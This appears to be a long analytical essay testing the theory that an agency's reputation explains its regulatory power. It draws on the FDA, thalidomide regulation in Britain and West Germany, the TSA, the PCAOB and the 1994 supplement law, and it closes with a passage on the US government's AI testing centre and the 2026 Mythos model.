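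As in 1938, the FDA had no serious competitor for the new powers over drug review, so Congress's choice is weak evidence about its reputation. Congress's decision about advertising is better evidence. The Federal Trade Commission had beaten the FDA in a long fight over advertising in 1938, but in 1962 Congress transferred authority over prescription drug advertising to the FDA, as a theory based on reputation would predict. However, the commission may not have resisted this time, because its chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, had come from Kefauver's staff.

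Congress did not trust the agency completely. The law gives the emergency power to the secretary alone, who cannot delegate it even to the head of the FDA. Eastland called the power a "potentially lethal weapon" and wanted the secretary to consult outside experts before using it. Kefauver praised Kelsey, but in the same speech he complained that Larrick, who ran the FDA, should have looked harder, years earlier, into Henry Welch's income from drug companies, which a grand jury was by then investigating.

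The FDA also had a smaller part in the bargaining than Carpenter's theory suggests. Cohen recalled that it was "largely out of this whole thing", and that the people making the decisions knew almost nothing about food and drug law. Larrick advised him, and the agency drafted some of the provisions, but senators, their aides and the department's political staff did most of the work. Carpenter credits the FDA and its allies in Congress together, but in 1962 the allies did so much that the case is better evidence for political entrepreneurship in general than for the power of an agency's reputation.

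His theory best explains what happened after the law passed. The law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but let officials decide what these were. Eastland had presented the standard partly as a protection for companies. He said most experts had often been wrong to condemn a new drug, so a company would need substantial evidence rather than general agreement among experts. The FDA used the same words to make companies run controlled trials. After a two-year grace period, it could also withdraw older drugs whose makers had no such evidence. Asterisk describes how drug companies then put their "regulatory affairs" departments at the center of their business, while courts deferred to the agency. The FDA achieved this without another disaster, although its veto was also much stronger than in the 1950s.

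## Disasters where no strong regulator existed

Thalidomide did far more harm in West Germany and Britain than in the United States, yet both countries took years longer to require companies to get official approval before selling a new drug. West Germany did not require approval until 1978. If public outrage were enough to create a strong regulator, it should have had the strictest drug law in the world by about 1963.

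### One drug, different countries

Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide in West Germany as Contergan, without a prescription, from 1957 to 1961. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) reports that the drug harmed some 5,000 children there, many of whom died young. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than 2,500, perhaps because it leaves out children who died early. The Distillers Company sold the drug in Britain from 1958 to 1961, according to *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*. Several hundred affected children survived there.

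| | United States | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children harmed | 17 | Hundreds | About 5,000 (some counts are lower) |
| Who could keep an unsafe new drug off the market in 1960 | The FDA | Nobody | Nobody |
| First change after the disaster | Stronger law, October 1962 | Voluntary committee, at work from January 1964 | Stricter registration, June 1964 |
| Approval before sale required by law | Safety review from 1938, explicit approval from 1962 | From 1971, under a 1968 Act | From 1978, under a 1976 Act |

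Because the United States had a head start, a fairer comparison is how long each country took to go from no review of new drugs to compulsory review. The United States took about eight months after the elixir deaths, while Britain took almost ten years after the withdrawal of thalidomide and West Germany took 16.

In East Germany, a central committee of experts had the power to block new drugs and refused to approve thalidomide. The online encyclopedia article *Thalidomide scandal* reports no known cases there. The committee worked in a dictatorship without a free press or competitive elections, so its legal power probably mattered more than the kind of public reputation Carpenter describes.

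### West Germany's register

When thalidomide went on sale in West Germany, a wartime ordinance of 1943 still banned new ready-made medicines unless the authorities granted an exception, according to *Rechtsgutachten Staatshaftungsfragen Duogynon*. The law professor Wolfgang Voit wrote this legal opinion for the federal health ministry, which wanted to know whether officials could have stopped Duogynon, a hormone drug that the Berlin company Schering sold as a pregnancy test and that some parents and researchers blamed for birth defects. The ordinance was a crude form of premarket review, and companies did not always respect it. Schering began selling Duogynon tablets in October 1958, six weeks before Berlin's health authority approved them. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the ordinance void in January 1959.

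West Germany's parliament passed the country's first national drug law in May 1961, six months before Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide, which it sold as Contergan. The law came out of decades of earlier work. Kirk's study of the Contergan case refuted the assumption, made by many people including some historians, that the law was a response to thalidomide.

The 1961 law required companies to register new medicines with the Federal Health Office, which had until then mainly done medical research and statistics. If a company's paperwork was complete, the office had to register the drug, even if it doubted the drug's safety. A parliamentary committee had decided that responsibility for safety and effectiveness should rest with the manufacturer. Only the states could ban a drug already on sale, and they needed proof of harm, not just suspicion.

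In November 1961, experts at an official hearing said Duogynon might cause birth defects. The Federal Health Office held talks with Schering during 1962, but that August it registered a new injectable version of the drug because it had no legal ground to refuse. Kelsey, by contrast, could delay thalidomide just by asking for more data.

The disaster did lead to an amendment in 1964. According to Simon (2013), it made two main changes. Companies had to test new ingredients adequately by current scientific standards, and drugs whose effects were not yet known became prescription-only for three years. The Federal Health Office could now refuse a drug if the company had not done enough tests, but it still could not refuse one because the results were alarming. Voit cites a 1974 legal dissertation that concluded the office had to register a drug even if the company's own documents cast serious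 doubt on its safety, although it should then warn the states.

In March 1971 ministry officials drafted a bill that would have let the office judge safety for itself, but parliament dissolved before passing it. The government founded an Institute for Drugs within the Federal Health Office in July 1975, and parliament passed a new Medicines Act in 1976. From January 1978 companies had to prove quality, effectiveness and safety before sale. The *History* published by BfArM, the institute's successor, calls the Contergan disaster "pivotal" for this change. It may have been, but its main result took 16 years, so the disaster cannot have worked through a sudden public outcry.

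The institute is also a problem for Carpenter's argument. It was less than three years old when it began to approve drugs, and it had no record as a gatekeeper. Its parent office was much older, but had spent the 1960s registering drugs it had no power to refuse.

### Britain's committee without legal power

British law in 1961 let anyone sell medicines anywhere, except those on a limited list of dangerous substances. Social Audit quotes a Labour health spokesman who said in 1963 that Parliament and the public had "suddenly" realized that manufacturers could sell drugs "however inadequately tested".

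The government asked a committee under Lord Cohen, a leading physician, what to do. In a statement printed in Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament, ministers accepted the majority's proposal for a voluntary Committee on Safety of Drugs. This new body would judge whether a company had done enough toxicity tests before trying a drug on patients and enough trials before selling it, and would collect reports of harm afterwards. Two members of Cohen's committee dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would be inadequate. The government replied that it was preparing a law, but that safety measures should not wait for it.

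The committee began work in January 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, a former professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), an admiring opinion column by a former assistant editor of the British Medical Journal, describes how it worked. The members were part-timers, mostly practicing doctors. A small full-time staff of doctors, most of whom had once worked in industry, examined each company's data on chemistry, pharmacology and toxicity. If they found a problem, they telephoned the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting. The final decision on whether a company could sell a drug took less than three months on average. Like the committee, Britain's AI Security Institute depends on agreement with the companies whose products it tests.

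Companies had several reasons to comply. According to the Spectator column, they understood that defying the committee would force the government to legislate. The committee's quick, informal decisions also suited them. The National Health Service paid for most prescriptions, so a company that ignored the committee would have offended its largest customer. Doctors had also promised to cooperate and might have refused to prescribe a drug the committee opposed.

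The industry had given ministers its assurances by April 1963, before the committee existed, so the committee's record cannot explain why companies first agreed. Dunlop's personal standing and the committee's conduct may explain why the companies kept their word.

It is hard to judge how strict the committee was. A minister's answer in Hansard (1972) confirms that it did not usually name the drugs companies submitted, so outsiders could not see which ones it had turned down. The Spectator columnist thought it had made no important mistake. But in October 1967 the pediatrician Isabel Gal warned in Nature that Duogynon, a hormone pregnancy test that Schering sold in Britain as Primodos, might cause spina bifida, a serious spinal defect. The link is still in dispute, but Sweden, Norway and the United States had all stopped such tests by 1975, and Britain did so only in 1978. Britain had a regulator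 with full legal powers for most of that time, so the voluntary system was not the only reason for the delay.

### Did the committee's record produce the law?

Britain was already planning to legislate before Dunlop's committee reviewed its first drug. A speaker in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1968) recalled that Cohen's group had recommended a voluntary system first and a statutory one later. Kenneth Robinson, the health minister who introduced the bill, had attacked the voluntary scheme while in opposition. He said that legislation had been "gestating for a good 10 years", which would put its origins before the thalidomide disaster.

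The committee's success may have delayed the law. In 1966, a member of Parliament asked when the committee would get stronger powers. Robinson replied that he would legislate "when Parliamentary time permits" and that companies were cooperating fully in the meantime (Hansard, 1966). He would probably have legislated sooner if a company's defiance had caused a scandal.

The committee had more influence on what the law contained. In Hansard's *Medicines Bill* debate, Robinson told the House of Commons that a bill written four years earlier, without the committee's experience, would have been "a less good Bill". He promised to keep its informal methods and use the legal procedures only as a backup. The licensing staff would work alongside the expert committees' staff, and officials could not refuse a drug on grounds of safety, quality or effectiveness without first consulting outside experts.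 Dunlop became the first chairman of the new Medicines Commission, the main advisory body.

The Medicines Act 1968 made ministers, rather than the committee, the licensing authority and left the experts to advise them. *Orphans in the Market* notes that the Act also required officials to judge effectiveness, which went beyond the committee's work on safety. The committee had asked for a permanent legal basis in its report for 1965, though it said that its lack of powers had not hampered it. This request resembles the bureaucratic entrepreneurship that Carpenter describes, but the minister already agreed.

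The Act took effect in 1971 and covered only new drugs. According to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, thousands of older products, including Primodos, stayed on sale without review. Officials began reviewing these products in 1975 because of a European directive and finished in 1990. The official *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987) concluded that the Act and its use of independent experts had lasted well. Not everyone thought the change was an improvement. Hartley and Maynard (1982) studied the costs and benefits of the new rules and even discussed a return to a voluntary scheme.

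### Was the missing agency to blame?

Neither Britain nor West Germany had an agency like the FDA in 1961, and both acted slowly, as Carpenter's theory would predict. Neither country had a body of experienced drug reviewers with a list of new powers it wanted. No official could become a national heroine for blocking a drug, because no official had the power to block one. West Germany's Federal Health Office had neither the powers nor the reputation to lead a campaign.

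But neither Britain nor West Germany had such an agency, and Britain had a working system about two years after thalidomide was withdrawn, while West Germany, which had more victims, took until 1978. The lack of an agency therefore can't explain the difference between them.

Legal tradition is a plausible explanation for the difference between Germany and Britain. German law held manufacturers responsible for their products and left enforcement of federal law to the states. A national veto therefore required a larger change than in Britain, where ministers could set up a committee without consulting Parliament. The 1959 court ruling had also just removed the only existing permit system, although the German parliament could still write a new one.

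Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn write that West Germany, unlike the United States, also left much of the regulation of drugs to doctors' own associations. Around 1970, the German Medical Association declared that it would not be responsible for checking companies' claims about their products. West Germany had no official warning against hormone pregnancy tests until the doctors' drug commission issued one in 1978. British doctors were also influential, but they sat on a committee that examined new drugs before sale.

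The strength of the drug industry explains less than it seems to. West Germany had the world's second-largest drug industry and a government friendly to it, but the United States had the largest and passed the strictest law. German companies' interests also changed. Simon reports that by the late 1960s West Germany was the world's leading drug exporter, and stricter rules in the countries that bought its drugs had made the weak 1961 law a burden on trade. European directives of 1965 and 1975 also required member states to tighten their laws. These pressures help explain why West Germany acted in the 1970s, long after the outrage had faded.

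Prosecutors tried Grünenthal employees from 1968 to 1970, and the case ended with a settlement and no convictions. Lawmakers may have waited for the outcome, since the ministry's draft law came only a few months later. But the trial also strengthened the case for a new law by showing how hard it was to prove in court that a drug caused harm. In Britain, the families' claims against Distillers lasted until 1973, but Parliament passed the Medicines Act before they were resolved, so unfinished litigation did not have to delay reform.

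The lack of a strong agency was therefore probably one of several causes of the delay, and these causes are hard to separate. A country that trusted doctors and manufacturers to judge drugs had little reason to build a strong agency before 1961 and little desire to build one quickly afterwards, so this trust could explain both the missing agency and the delay in passing a law.

West Germany had the most victims but made only modest changes for more than a decade, which is still strong evidence against the idea that disaster alone explains regulatory power. To find out whether a disaster can create a powerful regulator where no established agency existed, we need cases where a legislature acted fast.

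### The Transportation Security Administration

Before September 11, 2001, American airlines hired private companies to screen passengers, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the rules. Government auditors had criticized the screeners for years. The screeners were poorly paid, and their annual turnover exceeded 100 percent at many large airports. Hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the September 11 attacks.

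Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act within ten weeks of the September 11 attacks. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had no track record, and made it responsible for screening every airline passenger in the country. The TSA could also issue emergency security rules without first asking for public comment, though an oversight board of senior officials could overturn them.

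The new agency inherited the FAA's security staff, its rules and its small force of air marshals. Its first head, John Magaw, had directed the Secret Service, and its second, James Loy, had commanded the Coast Guard. Before the agency was created, the FAA had been about to publish a rule that would have made it certify private screening companies, and Congress's auditors had been comparing other arrangements, including a new federal agency. Congress rejected the FAA's modest plan and went well beyond it, choosing government screeners at almost every airport and taking the job away from the FAA despite its experience.

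The TSA kept its powers even though its first years were chaotic. It met the November 2002 deadline for placing federal screeners at more than 400 airports, but the cost of its main recruitment contract rose from $104 million to about $741 million, and in 2003 it had to dismiss more than a thousand screeners after belated background checks. Magaw lost his job after about six months. In April 2004 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general told Congress that government screeners and the private ones at five trial airports had performed "equally poorly" in tests.

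### The audit regulator

Auditors of American public companies largely regulated themselves until 2002. Their professional association wrote the auditing standards, firms reviewed each other's work, and a Public Oversight Board funded by the profession monitored the process. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and then destroyed documents.

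In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company in the United States. The board also writes standards, inspects firms and can fine or ban them. It therefore has a form of gatekeeping power, although it approves firms rather than individual audits.

The design for a new oversight body came after the Enron scandal but before WorldCom's. Harvey Pitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed one in January 2002, and in April the House passed a bill to create a fairly weak version. The Senate Banking Committee approved Paul Sarbanes's stronger version on June 18. A week later the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had overstated its earnings by $3.8 billion. The full Senate passed Sarbanes's bill on July 15 by 97 votes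 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed the final law on July 30. As with thalidomide, a shock rescued a strong bill that had already been written, but this bill created a new body instead of giving more power to an existing one.

The PCAOB relied on existing institutions even more than the TSA did. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its rules and budget. In April 2003 the board temporarily adopted the auditing profession's own standards, and it recruited many of its inspectors from the firms they would inspect.

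The board made a poor start. Its first chairman, William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, announced his resignation less than three weeks after his appointment. He had chaired the audit committee of a company that faced accusations of fraud, and Pitt had not told his fellow commissioners. Pitt resigned too. The board recovered under William McDonough, who had run the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In its first inspections, it found significant problems at all four of the largest accounting firms. Companies then complained that its 2004 standard for checking their internal controls cost too much, and the board replaced it in 2007.

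### Is a prior reputation necessary?

Congress gave both bodies strong powers before anyone could judge their work, so an agency does not need a reputation of its own to gain authority after a disaster. Carpenter could answer that the new bodies borrowed a reputation from the Secret Service, the Coast Guard or the SEC. This is partly right, since Congress was unlikely to trust a group of strangers. But almost any new government body employs somebody respectable, and if that counts as a reputation, no case could contradict the theory. The SEC's reputation was also poor in 2002, when many people blamed it for missing the frauds.

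A narrower version of the theory fits both cases better. In each, the existing system had a bad reputation, and Congress took work away from it. A poor record can therefore prevent an existing body from gaining new power, even though a new body can gain it without a good record.

Reputation may also affect how much freedom a legislature gives an agency. Congress gave the TSA strict deadlines and put the PCAOB under the SEC's supervision, while in 1962 it let the FDA decide what counted as an adequate trial. The emergency rules are an exception, because Congress gave an untried agency very wide discretion.

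The two American bodies also took over easier work than a drug regulator does. Screeners could learn to run a checkpoint in weeks, and auditors already had written standards. Judging whether a new drug is safe takes specialists and methods that a government cannot assemble so quickly. Britain's drug committee spent seven years developing both before the Medicines Act took effect, and Parliament still gave the final decision to ministers.

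## When the FDA lost power or trust

By 1989 the FDA had half a century of experience in judging new products and laws that let it block some of them, both of which Britain and West Germany lacked in 1961. That year a food supplement made more than 1,500 Americans ill and killed dozens. In 1994 Congress passed a law that made supplements harder to regulate.

### The L-tryptophan outbreak

Health food stores sold capsules of L-tryptophan, an amino acid, and magazines recommended it for insomnia, premenstrual tension and depression. In the summer and fall of 1989, some people who took it developed eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, which causes severe muscle pain and a sharp rise in one type of white blood cell. *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. Results of national surveillance* (1990) counted 1,531 cases and 27 deaths by July 1990. By August 1992, deaths had reached 38, according to an FDA letter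 to doctors.

The FDA reacted quickly. Douglas Archer (1991), a senior official in its food center, described the response to a congressional subcommittee. Headquarters received the first report, from an investigator in New Mexico, on November 7, 1989. Four days later, when officials knew of 30 cases and no deaths, they warned the public to stop taking L-tryptophan. On November 17 they asked companies to recall all supplements supplying at least 100 milligrams a day. They also stopped imports, which cut off the supply because all the raw material came from Japan. Some firms reformulated their pills to contain just under 100 milligrams, so in March 1990 the FDA extended the recall to almost every product with added L-tryptophan. Archer said fewer than 1 percent of the victims fell ill after the first recall. He was defending his own agency, but he gave much of the credit to state health officials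 and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC).

He also told the subcommittee that the pills had been illegal all along. Since 1958, companies had needed the FDA's approval to add most new substances to food, and in the early 1970s the agency had ended L-tryptophan's exemption from this rule. In 1977, while reorganizing its regulations, it restored the exemption by mistake. A court then ruled against the FDA in a seizure case because the manufacturer was entitled to rely on the printed rules. The agency dropped a second case in 1982, after five years of litigation. Congress had also passed the Proxmire Amendment in 1976, which stopped the FDA from limiting the strength of most vitamin and mineral pills. Officials decided more cases against L-tryptophan would be expensive and "not winnable" unless the pills hurt somebody.

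This product was already formally subject to a form of FDA premarket review, but the agency had stopped enforcing it. The outbreak gave the agency a reason to start again.

### The campaign against the FDA

David Kessler, who became commissioner after the outbreak, set up a task force on supplements in 1991. The task force suggested classifying amino acids as drugs, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. In June 1993 the FDA published a notice asking for comments on this and other options. It was also preparing to enforce a 1990 law that required scientific support for health claims on labels. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, where many supplement companies were based, had already persuaded Congress to delay those rules until the end of 1993, according to WholeFoods Magazine's *Industry trailblazers and the fight for health freedom*.

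Supplement companies told their customers that the FDA was about to take their vitamins away. *The Potent Politics of Vitamins* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) describes a television advertisement in which a SWAT team bursts into the actor Mel Gibson's house and seizes his pills. Health food stores set out form letters to Congress, and some gave discounts to customers who took part. On a national "blackout day", many stores refused to sell the products they said were under threat. Senator Barbara Boxer of California received 35,000 letters about supplements in a year, twice as many as she received about education.

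Greg Horn, an industry insider, estimates in *Greg Horn's business of nutrition* that one campaign produced about 2.5 million letters. He says the retailer GNC designed that campaign and paid for about half of the whole industry's effort. The industry therefore partly created the public outcry, much as Wiley and his allies in the press partly created the outcry of 1906. But about 100 million Americans took supplements, and many sincerely believed that the FDA was their enemy.

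An FDA official said the agency had "absolutely no plans" to adopt any of the options in its notice. A congressional aide who sympathized with the FDA told the Los Angeles Times that its officials had never understood the politics of the movement. In May 1994 a Senate committee rejected a stricter bill by its chairman, Edward Kennedy, and voted 12 to 5 to approve Hatch's bill, which 65 senators had sponsored.

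### What the 1994 law did

Congress passed the *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* that October, unanimously according to *Common questions and misconceptions about dietary supplements and the industry*. It changed the FDA's authority in several ways:

- Supplement ingredients no longer counted as food additives, so the FDA lost the approval power it had claimed over L-tryptophan.
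- In court, the government had to prove that a supplement was unsafe, and the judge would decide the question afresh. The 1938 Act had done the opposite for new drugs on both points.
- A company using an ingredient new to the American market generally had to send the FDA its evidence of safety 75 days before sale, but did not have to wait for approval.
- Labels could describe how a product affects the body if they added that the FDA had not evaluated the claim.
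- The health secretary could act at once against an "imminent hazard", and the FDA could set manufacturing standards modeled on those for food.

Congress also declared the FDA's 1993 notice "null and void". In 2001 the FDA acknowledged that a company could sell even L-tryptophan without premarket review if it had information it believed showed the product was safe. Import restrictions remained.

### Why the disaster did not produce premarket review

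One reason was that many people blamed the outbreak on an impurity in one company's product. Some studies traced more than 95 percent of the cases to that company, the Japanese manufacturer Showa Denko. Better manufacturing can prevent impurities, whereas premarket review makes more sense if the ingredient itself is dangerous. The FDA argued that L-tryptophan might be harmful even when pure, but it could not prove this. The recall had also ended the outbreak, so no continuing emergency kept the subject in the news.

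The FDA also lacked a suitable bill after the L-tryptophan deaths. In 1937 and 1962, its allies already had legislation before Congress when the scandal broke. This time the agency spent more than three years on a task force and a request for comments, and by then the industry's bill had the most support.

Existing customers also mattered, because the FDA's proposals threatened pills that millions of people took every day, while reviewing a new drug delays a product that few have ever taken. Congress had avoided a similar conflict in 1938 by exempting older drugs from the new safety review.

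The last reason was the FDA's reputation among these customers. The agency had long told them that a balanced diet was enough and that amino acid pills were a waste of money. Many regarded it as an agent of doctors and drug companies. This hostility predated the outbreak. A consumer backlash had produced the Proxmire Amendment 13 years earlier. Without such earlier evidence, a defender of Carpenter could explain away any defeat by claiming afterwards that the audience was hostile. His theory fits the case reasonably well if an agency can be trusted on prescription drugs and distrusted on vitamins, while the disaster explanation fits it badly. But the case also shows that companies can do everything Carpenter describes officials doing: draft a bill, recruit allies and tell the public what an event means. In the trade press, SupplySide Supplement Journal's *The history & future of the Dietary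 Supplement Health & Education Act* calls the law "The Kessler Act" on the grounds that the FDA commissioner helped provoke it.

A later scandal did not restore the lost power. According to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal, the FDA had to fight in court to keep ephedra, an herbal stimulant, off the market. Critics blamed the 1994 law, and in 2006 Congress required companies to report serious injuries but left the rest of the law largely unchanged. By then the industry was much bigger. *Dietary supplements in integrative oncology* reports that it grew from about 4,000 products in 1994 to more than 125,000 three decades later.

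### The polls after 2000

The FDA kept its veto over drugs, but Asterisk reports that public approval of the agency fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006. Most of the drop came after 2004, following the Vioxx scandal. Pharma Manufacturing cites Harris polls that put approval at 56 percent in 2004 and show a partial recovery to 45 percent in 2007. In the 2006 survey, which HispanicAd reported, 80 percent of adults said they were concerned about the FDA's ability to make independent decisions.

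In 2010, Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the decline was partly due to President George W. Bush's appointees, under whom many talented people left. He also blamed the fees that drug companies had paid since 1992 to fund reviews, which made the agency look dependent on the industry.

Yet Congress gave the FDA more authority when its ratings in these polls were almost at their lowest. A 2007 law gave the agency most of the powers over labels, follow-up trials and restrictions on sale that Henry Miller cites against Carpenter. Vioxx had hurt people, and many of them blamed the FDA, but legislators decided that the agency had been too weak. The 2007 law is one of the best cases for the disaster explanation. It also limits the lesson of the airport screeners and the auditors, because a poor record did not stop an existing body from gaining power.

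### Does protecting a reputation make a regulator too slow?

Approving Vioxx was the kind of mistake that Miller, who spent about 15 years at the FDA, thinks regulators fear too much. Few people notice when a good drug is late, so an official who wants to protect the agency's reputation, or their own career, will ask for another trial. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Miller points to the growing number of trials and patients in each application, longer trials and the soaring cost of bringing a drug to market. He adds that officials sometimes demanded proof that a drug was better than existing treatments, which the law did not require.

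Asterisk's reviewer, also a former FDA official, partly agrees but thinks the agency has changed. Company fees helped it more than double its staff between 2008 and 2019. It stopped lagging behind Europe, and in recent years it reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator. It also began to accept smaller trials for rare diseases and some cancers. AIDS and cancer patients had helped bring about this change. Protests by dying people made delays visible, so slowness could damage the agency's reputation too.

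The change addressed complaints about slow reviews better than complaints about costly trials, which take up most of a drug's development. In a study he led around 2008, Carpenter argued that the FDA's rush to meet review deadlines led to more safety problems after approval, though the agency disputed this. Still, the change shows that concern for reputation does not always make a regulator more cautious. Whether it does depends on which mistakes the agency's audiences can see.

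### Covid-19 vaccines

After the FDA reviewed the Covid-19 vaccines, its reputation suffered one of the sharpest falls in the agency's history, even though the pandemic should have improved it. The agency handled early Covid-19 tests badly, but Asterisk calls the outcome of its vaccine work a triumph. The FDA told vaccine makers at the start what evidence it would expect, advised them during their trials and had reviewers work around the clock on the results.

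The fall in trust was largely partisan. According to KFF, a health research organization, trust in the FDA's vaccine information has declined since 2020 as Democrats and Republicans have moved apart. In 2025, Donald Trump returned to office and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, his health secretary. KFF found that Democrats' trust in the FDA and the CDC on vaccines then fell, while Republicans' rose to about 10 percentage points above its 2023 level. People were judging the agency partly by who was in charge of it. Carpenter's theory allows for audiences that disagree, but it offers no obvious way for an agency to win back people who dislike it for reasons unrelated to its work.

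Trust in the main health agencies was nevertheless fairly high just before Trump's second term. The Partnership to End Addiction reports that 74 to 76 percent of Americans trusted the FDA, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health in 2024. That fell to 67 percent in 2025 and 60 to 62 percent in 2026. Qoshe's *Trust in CDC, FDA, NIH shrinks* (2026) attributes the latest survey to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. These polls asked a different question from the Harris polls, so they cannot show whether the public rated the FDA higher in 2024 than in 2006. The Independent's *Fewer than half of Americans trust the FDA and CDC* reports a 2025 KFF poll with a narrower question, in which only 46 percent were confident that federal health agencies could ensure safe and effective prescription drugs.

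### Political control in 2025 and 2026

The FDA lost more than 3,000 employees under Kennedy, Beasley reported in *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics* (Reuters, July 2026). Asterisk had earlier estimated the loss at 15 percent of the staff. The main drug-review center had six leaders in 18 months.

Political appointees also intervened in individual decisions. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, then the agency's second-ranking official, told vaccine staff to delay a decision on Novavax's Covid-19 vaccine. The FDA approved it a month later with unusual restrictions. Brenner also helped run a program that sped up reviews of drugs the administration favored, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). Vinay Prasad, the head of the vaccine center, refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, then reversed himself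 after the company reportedly went to the White House. The health department denies that politics rather than science drives such decisions.

Prasad left in April 2026, and Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May. Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a White House aide, to replace Makary but withdrew her name in November as Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, then resigned effective December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026), and Brenner became acting commissioner. Democrats will control the Senate from January, and some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, 2026).

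The agency has begun to rebuild. It announced in the summer that it would fill 2,200 posts, and in September it named permanent leaders for three of its product centers (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). More than 1,000 jobs were still open in November (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

### Which powers survived

| Power | Main basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an unapproved drug off the market | Statute | Intact |
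| Requiring further studies after approval | Statute | Intact, but often poorly enforced |
| Career scientists' control over individual decisions | Custom | Weaker |
| Setting standards that companies can plan around | Statute, guidance and custom | Less predictable |
| Requiring approval of new supplement ingredients | Statute, until 1994 | Lost |

The FDA has kept its veto over drugs through every fall in trust because only Congress can repeal it. Moderna's appeal to the White House shows that the veto is still strong, since the company could not sell its vaccine without FDA permission. As of July 2026, the FDA had also kept up its usual pace of approvals, according to a venture capital group quoted by Beasley.

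An agency can have a legal power and still use it poorly. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reports that hundreds of required studies were behind schedule. The delays may be due more to weak enforcement than to low trust.

The custom of leaving individual cases to the scientists gave way much faster. Secretaries and commissioners had mostly followed it for decades, although the law did not require them to. Elizabeth Jungman, a former chief of staff to the commissioner, told Reuters that the barrier between the agency's leaders and its drug reviews had been "perforated". The US government's AI testing centre also answers to political appointees.

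The damage to the FDA's conceptual power is harder to judge. The Newsday commentary *FDA turmoil* (2026) accuses the agency of adopting new standards based on opinion rather than science. But other countries still use methods the FDA developed. From 2015 China brought its drug rules closer to those of the FDA and other leading regulators, and Asterisk reports that Chinese drugs now account for 26 percent of global licensing deals, up from almost none. The FDA's methods thus gained influence abroad while its reputation at home declined.

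Carpenter expected the FDA's reputation and power to fall together. Both fell in 2025 and 2026, but the order of events does not clearly support him. About three-quarters of Americans trusted the agency in 2024, and much of the measured decline in trust came after the new administration began to cut staff and overrule the agency's scientists. The FDA's good reputation with the public did not protect its scientists' independence from an administration that distrusted them.

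## The US AI testing centre and the incidents of 2026

The US government's AI testing centre answers to the same administration that overruled the FDA's scientists, and it has much less legal protection than the FDA. It cannot block a product, and no act of Congress defines its job. In 2026, alarms about advanced AI led the government to take more control over the release of new models, but it gave that control to other offices.

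### A testing centre without a statute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards for industry. The institute's staff drafted guidelines for developers and, according to NIST, tested a model with their British counterparts before its release.

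OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let NIST examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that these agreements did not make the testing public and left out other leading developers.

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but he kept the institute. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had served as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre stayed within NIST, and the department expected it to work with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

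The centre was renamed for a second time in 2026, becoming CAISSI after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). Under its current mandate, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so the centre partly promotes the industry whose products it tests.

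The US testing centre has little money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, put its funds for the year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute had almost six times as much. The US centre's staff was small, but Transformer judged that it included some of the best technical talent in Washington, such as Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

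The centre's best-known reports are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it described security weaknesses in models from the company DeepSeek, and on May 1, 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told the centre to study whether Chinese models censored their answers or repeated the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate.

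### April and May: Mythos and a lost director

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Because of the danger, the company gave only about 40 organizations access. Fortune (2026) described how worry about Mythos pushed the administration toward the kind of oversight it had criticized under Biden.

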